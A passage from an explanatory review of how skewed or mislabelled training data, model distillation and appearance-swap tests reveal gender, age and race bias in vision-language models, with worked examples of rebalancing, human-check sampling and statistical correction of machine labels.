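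A rare emotion contributes little to χ², even if all its examples come from one group. V is about 0.24 for the set with no angry women, only slightly above the 0.19 for AffectNet as collected. A developer who relied on V could therefore overlook a skew that led to a 44-point gap.

*Biased Heritage* also concludes that stereotypical bias carries over more strongly than representational bias, but its correlations are weak evidence for this. Across all the experiments, V had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with the measures of model bias, while those for the measures of representational bias were weaker than 0.15. But two thirds of the models came from experiments designed to induce stereotypical bias, which could hide a smaller effect of representational bias. In the representational experiment alone, one correlation reached 0.83. A rank correlation also measures how consistently two things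 rise together, not how much they rise. If a gap grew with every increase in skew, the correlation would be 1 even if the gap only went from one point to two. The gaps in hit rate from the 2024 study are better evidence that stereotypical bias usually does more damage.

The effect of representational bias also looks weaker on some measures than on others. When the share of women in the training data varied between 20% and 80%, demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each label to each group, barely changed, while measures that compare hit rates changed noticeably.

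Models trained on the skewed sets were also less accurate, with error rates up to 5% higher when the researchers removed women from a class. They take this as evidence against the common view that developers must give up accuracy to gain fairness. However, the test images were much less skewed than the training images. If nearly all the angry people a system encountered were men, using gender as a cue could improve its overall accuracy while making it less accurate for angry women.

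Both studies treat AffectNet's human labels as correct. Chen and Joo found that such labels are biased for happy and angry faces, and that traditional corrections don't fully remove the bias from trained models. If the annotators judged women's and men's expressions differently in both the training and the test images, a model that learned their bias would be scored as accurate in these experiments.

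### Rebalancing image-text data

Balancing data is harder for a model like CLIP, which learns from captions that can mention anything. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to find out how much balancing helps. They distinguish representation bias, such as a model favouring "man" over "woman" in general, from association bias, such as linking nurses with women. These correspond to representational and stereotypical bias in a dataset.

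Their method gives each image-text pair a weight q, the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it involves a given occupation, and let π be the target share of women. The weights must bring two averages close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition brings the share of women in the whole dataset to the target, and the second does the same within an occupation. For example, if the target is 50% and there are 800 female and 200 male nurses, keeping every man and one in four women would satisfy the second condition. The method kept about 90% of the data overall.

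The researchers trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs. To measure representation bias, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "man" and "woman" on 8,000 general images. Balancing the data reduced this bias, but training for longer on the original data did not. The data used last had a large effect, even when they made up only the final tenth of training. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct representation bias, but a later short round on unbalanced data can bring it back.

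Association bias changed more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, not on whether that part came first or last. The authors therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

They also tried removing links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. They reasoned that CLIP might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The change reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

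The researchers then trained SigLIP, a newer design, on ten billion examples, with and without balancing. They gave it one image of a man and one of a woman, and made it choose which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
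| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the difference. With a difference of 29.9 points remaining, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time. The researchers had to infer gender and occupation from the images and text, so labelling errors may have caused the balancing to miss some people and leave some associations in place. They also included the extra conditions on objects, which had made association bias worse in CLIP, so simpler balancing might have worked better.

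Balancing made the CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. SigLIP, trained on data filtered for quality, improved slightly at both tasks.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) applied de-biasing techniques to its training data and reported better fairness than SigLIP. It also changed the training recipe and used more diverse data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the de-biasing.

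Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained, so skew in their own fine-tuning data may matter more than skew in the original training data. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites research on vision models in which bias from the original training affected the final model only if the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased.

### When a model copies, averages out or amplifies labelling errors

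The experiments so far changed who appears in the data. To test the effect of a VLM's labelling errors, researchers could train the same model twice on the same photographs, once with the VLM's labels and once with human labels, and compare the two versions' errors by group. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published for gender, age, formality or emotion.

An example shows why the result is hard to predict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same half smile, and human viewers label them all "happy". A VLM labels some of them "happy" and the rest "neutral". A developer then trains a student model on the VLM's labels. The student can tell women from men, and it always gives a person the label that is most common among similar-looking people in the training data.

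| Labelled "happy" by the VLM | Pattern in the VLM's errors | Labelled "happy" by the student | Student matches the VLM | Student matches the viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 women, 60 men | None the student can detect | 100 women, 100 men | 70% | 100% |
| 80 women, 60 men | VLM misses smiles partly hidden by a beard or hand | 80 women, 60 men | 100% | 70% |
| 60 women, 40 men | None the student can detect | 100 women, no men | 60% | 50% |

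In the first row, most labels are right for both groups and the errors look random, so they average out when the student is trained. In the second row, the student reproduces the errors because their cause can be detected from its inputs. In the third row, "neutral" is the most common label for men, and the student widens a 20-point gap to 100 points.

As with GenUser, testing against the labeller's own answers would be misleading, because the student that copies every error would get a perfect score, while the one that is always right would score only 70%.

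Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Copying becomes more likely if the student learns from the VLM's probabilities instead of single labels. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022) proves this for a simple linear classifier. A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an image is on, but a score also shows how far the image is from the boundary. With m input features, a student that matches the scores on m + 1 sufficiently different images recovers the original classifier exactly, including its errors.

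### Evidence from distillation and pseudo-labels

The closest experiments to the missing one are studies of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Ojha and colleagues trained gender classifiers on FairFace. A student trained without a teacher was about equally accurate for all races. When the student learned from a teacher that was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one race, its accuracy for that race rose somewhat, but less than its overall accuracy. They describe this as a fair student becoming unfair.

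Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that a teacher can also make a student fairer. They trained models to detect smiles in CelebA's celebrity photographs and compared results for people labelled "young" and "not young". They measured the larger of two gaps between the groups, the gap in hit rate or the gap in false-alarm rate. This gap was 6.11 points for a student trained alone, 4.69 for the teacher, and between 4.98 and 6.02 for students that learned from the teacher.

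The best of these students learned from probabilities that the researchers had softened by dividing the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature. For the station photograph in the first section, a temperature of 10 would change 51%, 35% and 14% to about 35%, 34% and 31%. Softening gives the less likely answers more influence on the student. Fairness did not keep improving at temperatures of 20 and above, because the probabilities were almost equal and contained little information.

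The two studies' results are compatible. The teacher was less fair than the student in one study and fairer in the other, and in both the student's fairness moved towards the teacher's. The students in both studies also learned from human labels, whereas a student trained only on a VLM's labels would have nothing to correct the VLM's errors.

Students can also be more biased than their teachers. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) found this for many student text models with 6 to 12 layers, while smaller students were mostly less biased than their teachers.

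Pseudo-labelling is closer to how developers use VLMs. A model learns from a small set of human labels, labels a larger set itself, and then trains on both. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found that groups with high accuracy at the start tend to gain the most, while those with low accuracy may get worse. In one test on objects and animals, accuracy rose for cars and fell for dogs. This is probably because the model gives more wrong labels to groups it recognises poorly, and further training reinforces those errors. If a VLM recognises young adults well and seniors poorly, adding more photographs with its labels to the training data could widen the gap.

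A student model can still outperform the teacher that labelled its data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed strong students that learn only from a weaker teacher's labels. In their mathematical model, the student always does better than the teacher if it has enough labels and the minority group's share is the same in the teacher's training data and the newly labelled data. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may do no better than the teacher even with unlimited labels.

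Experiments on several image datasets supported this theory, which suggests that a VLM trained mostly on young adults could be a poor teacher for an app with many older users, even if the app has millions of photographs. However, the theory assumes that the student has better internal representations than its teacher, whereas developers often train a small model on a large VLM's labels.

### What classifiers can't show about generators and dialogue systems

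None of these experiments trained a system that writes replies or generates images. Researchers can count an expression classifier's errors because it chooses one of seven labels, but if a dialogue system wrote more condescending replies to older women, a hit rate would not show it.

Results from small datasets may also fail to hold at larger scales. The experiments that disagree about whether a small skew is safe used about 9,000 and 117,000 images, and large generative models train on far more. Before fine-tuning, these models have already trained on many images of angry women, which might limit the effect of a skewed dataset. But they are also better at recognising gender, which might make them quicker to use it as a cue. The existing experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

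Large models can pick up a skew from labelled examples in the prompt, without any training. *BiasICL* (2025) tested this in VLMs on medical images. When positive labels were more common for one group in the examples, most models gave that group more positive predictions. The average predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30% on one set of images and about 10% on another. A developer could cause the same problem when labelling formality, for instance if every "formal" example in the prompt shows a man.

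The missing experiment for a dialogue system such as Pictor would be fairly simple. Researchers could have people relabel PicPersona-TOD's photographs, rewrite the conversations to match the new labels, and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. If the model then replied less childishly to young-looking adults, or its weaker results with neutral and negative users improved, the original labels would be the likely cause of whichever problem improved.

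## Experiments that change only the user's appearance

Researchers can test a finished system without knowing anything about its training data by sending it the same request with two different photographs and comparing the replies. The photographs show the same scene, but the person in them differs in apparent gender, race or age. These appearance-swap experiments have found differences in the jobs, salaries and life stories that VLMs assign to people. They provide less evidence about whether a user who looks old or sad gets worse service.

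### How a swap test works

Suppose the traveller on the station platform asks a shopping assistant for a coat to wear to a wedding. The researchers send the request with the original photograph, then with a version that shows a woman of the same age in the same blazer. They score each reply, for example by the price of the coats it recommends, and do the same for many photographs:

effect of appearance = average over photographs of (score for version A − score for version B)

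Comparing each photograph with its own edited version cancels out the effects of background, clothing and lighting. Many models' replies vary at random, so researchers need several runs per version or settings that remove the randomness.

Comparing ordinary photographs of women and men is riskier. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) points out that a model may credit people in suits with more skills, which will look like gender bias if more of the men wear suits. The study tested 22 open models on 5,000 ordinary photographs, after using another VLM to remove pictures that revealed someone's job. Other differences, such as facial expression, could remain.

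### Forced choices and free replies

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) describes an early swap experiment using an image set called PAIRS. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney to create 50 everyday scenes, each in four versions showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They showed all 200 images to four open models.

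In 20 scenes, the person's job was ambiguous. For someone in hospital scrubs, for example, the researchers asked whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. They scored the male-dominated job as 1, the female-dominated one as −1, and any other answer or a refusal as 0. All four models' answers scored significantly higher for men than for women. In 20 other scenes, the researchers asked about social status, and three models' answers favoured white people, two of them significantly. The last ten scenes could show either a crime or something innocent, such as a burglar or a homeowner at a window, and no model's answers differed significantly by race.

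Ten scenes are too few to rule out a small difference, and the models' free replies to the same images did differ by race and gender. When the researchers asked for stories and descriptions of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, words about crime or prison were typical of replies about the Black man for all four models, the white man for three, the Black woman for two and the white woman for none. Gender mattered at least as much as race for this image. In a courtroom scene, three of the models linked a Black man or woman with crime, and none did so for the white man or woman. Each word list is based on only 18 replies, so chance also affects which words appear. For example, one list of words typical of the white woman includes "olivia", presumably a name that LLaVA made up for her.

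Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, with 171,000 synthetic images in sets that also varied age and body type. They collected over 57 million replies, mostly from five open models. Within each set, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score from the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked one version of LLaVA for five keywords about the person, the difference averaged 0.21 in sets that varied gender and physical characteristics.

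That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, since the highest and lowest scores will differ whenever replies vary at random. Images of obese people accounted for 60% to 80% of the most toxic replies in those sets, which is stronger evidence. Replies about obese and old people also contained the fewest words associated with competence. Words typical of replies about old men included "grumpy" and "curmudgeon", but also "wise".

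The same models gave most groups similar numerical ratings for qualities such as job performance, although they often rated obese people lower. A developer who tested only ratings could therefore miss differences in free text, which is what a dialogue system writes. GPT-4o also refused the keyword request for 4% to 6% of images of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups.

### Editing real photographs

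Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used a Google image model to change only the face, making ten versions of each photograph to cover five races and two genders. They then showed VLMs two versions and asked which person earned more, was better educated or would be more comfortable to approach.

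The table shows how often, on average, the favoured group won when two groups met. No preference would give 50%.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns more | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Who is better educated | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| Who is more comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

The models tended to choose men in comparisons of income and women in comparisons of safety. But a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so Gemini's 93% doesn't mean that it would estimate very different incomes. The researchers also discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

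In a second task, closer to a real decision, the model received a job title, a short biography and one of the edited portraits, and was asked to recommend a salary. Changing only the face could change the recommendation, but the size and direction of the gaps depended on the model and the occupation. Racial gaps were largest for chief executives, and gender gaps were usually smaller.

To measure how much the rest of a photograph matters, Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on the edited photographs with its answers on ordinary web photographs. They measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall distribution. For salary, the departure was about 12 times as large on the web photographs as on the edited ones for Middle Eastern people, and 2.5 times as large for men. For education, the departure for Black people was twice as large on the edited photographs. Uncontrolled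 scenes can therefore hide bias as well as exaggerate it, though the two collections also cover different occupations.

Edited pairs can still differ in more than the intended attribute. Chen and colleagues warn that their edits may change a person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar. Synthetic pairs that vary age need particular care because image generators associate anger with middle age, so making someone look older might also make them look angrier. A useful control would replace a face with that of another person of the same age, gender and race. If the replies changed just as much, the intended attribute would probably not be the cause.

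Some pairs are also hard to make. *Physiognomy Revisited* includes examples of an image model refusing to change someone's apparent race on the grounds that the edit could reinforce stereotypes.

### Explicit and implicit bias

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested five VLMs for explicit and implicit bias. They tested for explicit bias by asking direct questions about people, and looked for implicit bias while the model helped with another task. They used 700 web photographs of people in seven occupations, but did not match the scenes.

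GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8% of multiple-choice questions about a person's income, education, politics or religion. But all five models answered yes-or-no questions about whether one person earned more or was better educated than another. The researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the question the second time so that a consistent model would change its answer. The models changed their answers for 0% to 11.4% of 70 pairs on income and 0% to 21.4% on education.

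A model can score low even when it makes a claim about every pair, because always answering "no" gives a score of zero. The pairs were random people in the same occupation, so a high score shows that a model ranked people by their photographs, but not that it ranked them by race or gender.

One implicit task was to describe the photographs. Some differences in the descriptions looked stereotypical, such as Midjourney's use of "nurse" for women, but others could be accurate. For example, "hijab" was typical of descriptions of women, and some of the women may well have been wearing one.

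In the other implicit task, the model helped a user fill in a personal information form by guessing the missing entries. The models made rigid associations, such as between being Asian and being Buddhist. Huang and colleagues conclude that bias was stronger here than in the direct questions. However, the image in this task showed only a form, with no person in it. The result is evidence that a model may fill in a user's profile with stereotypes once it has a label such as "Asian", but it doesn't show that the user's face triggers them.

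### Statistical significance and the size of a gap

*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a benchmark covering gender, race, age and skin tone. It uses 5,010 real photographs of different people rather than swapped pairs. The researchers asked five small open models whether the person in each photograph had each of 100 personality traits, such as "honest" or "greedy". They worded each question five ways and recorded the probability of "yes".

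The GRAS score is the number of traits, out of 100, for which the probability differs significantly between groups with at least one wording, averaged over the four attributes. The models scored between 98 and 100, which the GRAS paper calls extremely high bias. But the score doesn't measure the size of the differences, and with thousands of photographs even tiny differences are significant. If half of the 3,570 photographs used for gender show women, and the probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gap of 0.7 points is significant. Testing five wordings also raises the score. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would still score about 23, because at least one test would be significant by chance for about 23% of traits.

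One version of LLaVA gave people in their twenties above-average probabilities for 78% of the positive traits and none of the negative ones. It gave people in their sixties above-average probabilities for 8% of the positive traits and 62% of the negative ones. Most of the other models also rated people in their fifties unfavourably, but BLIP-2 did not. All five models associated negative traits more with men than with women, which agrees with the tests of 22 open models in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*. The main weakness is that the researchers could not control for facial expression. If the older people in the photographs smiled less, LLaVA might be reacting to that.

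Few results were null. LLaVA's answers did not differ significantly by age for "caring" and "compassionate", or by skin tone for "brave" and "heroic".

#### When a model judges everyone

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, tested whether VLMs make judgements that a face can't support. They asked eight models 69 questions about each of 1,505 real photographs, covering hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions supplied the necessary facts, for instance that a candidate was qualified. For most of the others, such as whether someone was a suspect or a police officer, the correct answer was "cannot tell".

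The rate of adverse answers such as "suspect" differed between groups by an average of only 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The models varied much more in how often they answered correctly, from 93.8% for Ovis2.5 to 21.9% for Llama 3.2. Llama assigned a role or status in 99.0% of the relevant cases where it should have said "cannot tell". That rate differed between groups by just 0.7 points because Llama made unsupported guesses about nearly everyone.

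Khazaie and colleagues also warn that a small percentage-point gap can produce a large ratio. InternVL3 gave adverse healthcare answers for 0.9% of questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, a ratio of nine. But with 171 Asian people and six relevant questions, 0.1% is about one answer, so the ratio could easily have been much smaller or larger. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave adverse answers for 3.5% of questions about men and 0.8% of those about women, a result based on far more answers. Khazaie and colleagues report no significance tests, and the photographs again show different people, so clothing or expression could contribute to the gaps.

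### A photograph or a written description

A system can receive the user's photograph, a written label derived from it, or both. Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *A Thousand Words or An Image*, compared these options by asking five VLMs to play 40 characters, each with an age, gender, occupation and city. The model received a generated picture of the character, a detailed text description, the picture with a short description, or the picture with that short description printed on it. It then answered 60 questions in character.

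The text had much more influence than the picture. GPT-4o judged the text-based reply a better fit for the character than the picture-based one in about 98% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Nine human judges also rated text higher, but by a smaller margin, with average scores of 3.25 for text and 2.71 to 2.84 for the three kinds of picture. Printing the description on the picture helped on some measures. GPT-4o's score for staying consistent with the character was 3.03 with the picture alone, 3.44 with the text and 3.91 with the printed description.

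The form of the input can alter content as well as style. In one example, the model played a chef choosing music for a school reunion. It picked songs from the 1990s when given the picture and hits from the early 2000s when given the text, perhaps because the chef looked older in the picture.

These results suggest that a wrong label in words could do more harm than a photograph that misleads in the same way. They may not apply to a system like Pictor, which adapts mainly to the photograph itself. The models in this experiment also imitated the person in the picture, while an assistant has to serve that person.

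### Good service or stereotyping

Most of these experiments ask a model about someone in a photograph, whereas a shopping assistant or service robot sees its own user. That user may want it to adapt, so differences between replies aren't necessarily a fault. Fraser and Kiritchenko expect identical treatment when the question is whether someone is a doctor or a nurse, but they doubt that stories about different people should be indistinguishable.

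Adapting to an older or sadder person can be good service. Hu, Qu and colleagues note in *Polite or Direct?* (2022) that long exchanges for simple tasks can overburden users, particularly older ones, so a shorter conversation may help. Someone who has just missed the last train may prefer a sympathetic reply to a cheerful one.

The objection is that the system acts on a guess about the person, then on a guess about what such people want. Both guesses can be wrong. VLMs often underestimate the ages of people over 70, and a stern face at rest may look unhappy. Even a correct age is weak evidence of someone's preferences. Hu and colleagues identified four types of user among older adults using a smart display. The types differed in whether they cared more about social contact or usefulness, and in whether they preferred to lead or follow.

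*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) tested formal and informal voice assistants on 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 people aged 65 to 80. The older group preferred the informal assistant, especially those who scored low on agreeableness, while the younger group accepted both about equally. The older group's preference contradicts the assumption that older people want formality, but 24 participants are too few to support a general rule that they want informality.

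A rule based on age may also achieve little in practice. Suppose 60% of users over 70 prefer an informal assistant, and the default is formal. Switching all of them to informal would raise the share who get the style they want from 40% to 60%. If the VLM recognises only 40% of them as over 70, the share rises to just 48% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%). Asking users which style they prefer would take one question and suit nearly everyone.

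Evidence on whether adapting to users' appearance helps them or stereotypes them would have to come from the users. The judges who rated PicPersona-TOD's conversations assessed whether replies suited the person in the picture, so a reply that fit a stereotype well could earn a high rating. In a better test, older users would try an adapted and an unadapted assistant without knowing which was which, then say which they preferred. Researchers would also record whether the users completed the task. If most older users did better with the adapted version, and those whose age the system misjudged did no worse, that would support adaptation.

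The researchers should also vary the user's words independently of the face. They could pair a young-looking and an older-looking face with the same fluent, technical request. An assistant that simplified its reply only for the older face would be following a stereotype, because the request was better evidence of what the user could understand. If it simplified its replies to hesitant requests whichever face came with them, it would be responding to the user's words.

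Changes in substance need a stricter standard than changes in tone. A user can easily ignore a gentler greeting, but can't know that the assistant left out a cheaper hotel or a more demanding walking tour. Swap tests can detect such omissions by comparing the options and prices in each reply as well as the wording.

### Whether the labels are to blame

An unequal reply seldom reveals its cause. If an assistant talks down to older women, it may have learned this from skewed labels, from web text, or from conversations that a language model wrote to match people's appearance. If researchers retrained the assistant on corrected labels, swap tests could measure how much the original labels had contributed:

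effect of the labels = gap between replies with the original labels − gap between replies with the corrected labels

If the hotels the assistant recommended to older-looking users were £20 a night cheaper after training on the original labels, and £5 cheaper after training on the corrected ones, the label errors would account for £15 of the gap and something else for the remaining £5.

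## Tests of ways to reduce the skew, and the rules that apply

Developers can reduce skew while collecting photographs, labelling them, analysing the labels or training a model. Each method has drawbacks, and some common methods can make the skew worse. European Union law also limits what developers may infer from a face and how they may use those inferences.

### Asking people to describe themselves

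FHIBE, a test collection from Sony AI, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that participants sent in pictures of themselves, consented to the pictures being used to test AI systems for bias, and stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment.

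Self-reported labels can reveal mistakes that a VLM and human annotators might share. CLIP often got the gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". BLIP-2, another older VLM, gave the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". If the reference labels had come from annotators who also judged by hair, some of these errors would have counted as correct.

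Sony collected 28,703 images at $10.75 each and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It published 10,318 of the images, so each published image cost about $74, not including the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. That is affordable for a test set that many developers share, but not for millions of training images.

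Models may also score higher on FHIBE than they would on ordinary user photographs. Its subjects tend to be centred and close to the camera, and many models scored higher on it than on web-scraped test sets. Everyone in it is between 18 and 75, so it can't be used to measure how often a VLM mistakes children for adults. It covers 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, but the median combination has only nine images, so one mistake changes its error rate by 11 percentage points.

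Self-reports work best for age and gender. They work less well for emotion because participants could send photographs from as early as 2011, and few people could say reliably how they felt in a picture from years ago. They also work less well for formality because it depends on what other people consider formal, not just the wearer's opinion.

An app developer could collect self-reports much more cheaply by asking users an optional question when they upload a photograph. The answers would provide reference labels for the app's own pictures, although the people who answer may differ from those who skip the question.

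### Letting the model answer "unclear"

An "unclear" option prevents some forced guesses, but a model may use it more for one group than another. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose among 16 texts about gender, some of which left it unspecified. CLIP chose an unspecified text for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she". They interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default kind of person.

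If a developer runs this test on 100 people who use "he" and 100 who use "she", then drops everyone without a gender label, only 31 of the first group and 62 of the second remain. The evenly split collection becomes two thirds women. In LAION-400M, the classifier labelled race as "unclear" for more than half of the people, and nobody knows how far off the remaining shares are.

This skew comes from dropping the photographs marked "unclear", not from offering that option. Developers can keep the option, leave those photographs in the dataset and have people label a random sample of them.

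### Requiring several models to agree

Many developers keep a label only if several models agree on it. This works well if the models are usually right and make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel a random 5% of men as women, all three will mislabel only about one man in 8,000.

It works badly for a group that the models usually get wrong. Take the earlier example of a VLM that recognises 40% of seniors and labels 1% of other people as seniors. Suppose three such models make their errors independently, and the developer keeps only the photographs on which they agree about whether the person is a senior:

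| | Seniors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 100 | 900 |
| All three models are right | 6.4 | 873.3 |
| All three models are wrong | 21.6 | 0.001 |
| Kept | 28 | 873.3 |

Seniors make up 10% of the collection but 3% of the photographs kept, and only 0.7% according to the labels. With a single model, the labelled share would have been 4.9%. Majority voting would also worsen the undercount, since at least two of the three models would recognise only 35% of the seniors.

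If the models share all their errors, requiring them to agree removes none of those errors. Three models that miss the same 60 seniors will agree on every photograph, and the developer may take this as proof that the labels are right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

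These were text questions, but the three VLMs that Hrynenko and colleagues checked also agreed on many wrong answers about photographs. Agreement between models is therefore useful for choosing which photographs to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

### Spreading human checks evenly across groups

A random sample of photographs contains few people from small groups. If seniors make up 10% of the people in a collection of 10,000 photographs, a developer who checks 500 at random will find about 50 seniors. One solution is to use the VLM's labels to choose an equal number of photographs from each group to check.

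With the error rates above, the VLM labels 490 people "senior", 400 of them correctly, and misses 600 seniors among the other 9,510. A developer who checks 250 photographs from each group will find about 204 seniors in the first and 16 in the second, or about 220 in total, compared with about 50 in a random sample of 500.

The developer must then weight the results by how many photographs each check represents. Without weights, seniors would appear to make up 44% of the collection (220 / 500). With weights, the estimate is close to the truth:

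490 × 204/250 + 9,510 × 16/250 ≈ 1,008 seniors, or 10.1%

Sampling the groups evenly makes this total slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points instead of 2.6 for a random sample, because each of the 16 missed seniors now represents 38 people. Developers who mainly want totals should therefore sample at random or check more of the large group, while those studying a small group's labels should sample evenly.

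### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Treating machine labels as if they were observations produces too many false findings, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns. Using only the human labels avoids this but wastes the information in the machine labels. Prediction-powered inference uses both. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator, which for a share is:

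estimate = λ × machine share in unchecked photographs + (human share in checked photographs − λ × machine share in checked photographs)

λ (lambda) sets how much weight the machine labels get. At 0, the formula ignores them and gives the human share. At 1, it takes the machine share and adds the error found in the checked photographs.

Suppose people check a random 500 of 10,000 photographs and find 47 seniors (9.4%). The VLM labelled 22 of the 500 as seniors (4.4%), of whom 18 really are, and it labelled 4.9% of the other 9,500. With λ = 1:

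estimate = 4.9% + (9.4% − 4.4%) = 9.9%

The VLM found a slightly smaller share of seniors in the checked photographs than in the rest. This suggests that the sample happened to underrepresent seniors, so the formula slightly raises the estimate from the human labels. The margin of error falls from about 2.6 points with the human labels alone to about 2.3 with the formula.

That is a small gain. Without the VLM, the developer would need to check about 650 photographs instead of 500 to get the same precision, so the 9,500 extra machine labels are worth about 150 human ones. At the prices given in the first section, 150 human labels would cost about $12 and the machine labels about $19. The method mainly benefits developers who already have machine labels for another purpose or whose model is more accurate. With machine gender labels that are 95% correct, 500 human checks would give the same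 precision as almost 2,000 human checks alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. If the VLM labels everyone "adult", both machine shares of seniors are zero and the formula returns the human share, so the method has no effect. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain when an AI judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

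The correction works because the machine labels for the checked and unchecked photographs have the same expected average, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains. This is true if the checked photographs are a random sample from the same collection, but not if they are a convenient set of studio portraits. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, the method doesn't require error rates measured elsewhere.

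#### Relating the labels to something else

Researchers often want to know whether one thing depends on another, such as whether women smile more than men in a dataset. Design-based supervised learning extends the same idea to such questions. For each photograph that people have checked, the method calculates:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of checking this photograph

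The method uses the prediction alone for unchecked photographs. Suppose the prediction gives a 30% probability that someone is smiling, people check one photograph in 20, and they find that this person is smiling. The corrected value is 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.05 = 14.3. This value is meaningless for one person, but the average over many photographs is right because only one in 20 gets such a large correction. The probability of checking can differ between photographs, so the method also works when people sample evenly across groups.

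In the earlier example of a false 10-point gap in smiling, the human checks would on average lower the women's figure by 2.5 points and raise the men's by 7.5, making the two figures equal. If the gender labels also come from a VLM, people have to check those too.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether it helps to keep a model's probabilities instead of only its most likely answer. They had three language models estimate category probabilities for news sentences, online comments and protest reports, then used the results to estimate differences between groups of texts, such as how much more hate speech one platform had than another.

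Without human labels, keeping the probabilities reduced the error in only five of nine comparisons. With human labels, it reduced the error in all nine, by 3.4% to 20.8% with a simple prediction-powered correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. The gains may differ for photographs.

The results also show that correction does not always help. On hate speech, the simple correction did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models. In five of the six comparisons on hate speech and protests, uncorrected probabilities had smaller errors than those corrected by design-based supervised learning. With only a few hundred human labels, correction removes bias but adds random error, so it can increase the total error if the bias is small. On the news sentences, however, it reduced one model's error from 16.8 points to 11.3. A developer needs some human labels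 to know whether correction will help.

Both methods correct totals and comparisons but not individual labels, so they don't help a filter find children wrongly labelled "adult". They also treat the human label as correct, so if annotators see women's smiles as happier than men's, that bias remains in the corrected result.

### Training that allows for skewed or wrong labels

Reweighting gives some images more influence during training so that a group and a label are no longer linked. The usual weight is the number of images we would expect with that group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. AffectNet has 6,962 images of angry women and 17,803 of angry men. If women are half of the dataset, we would expect 12,383 of each, so each image of an angry woman gets a weight of about 1.78 and each image of an angry man about 0.70.

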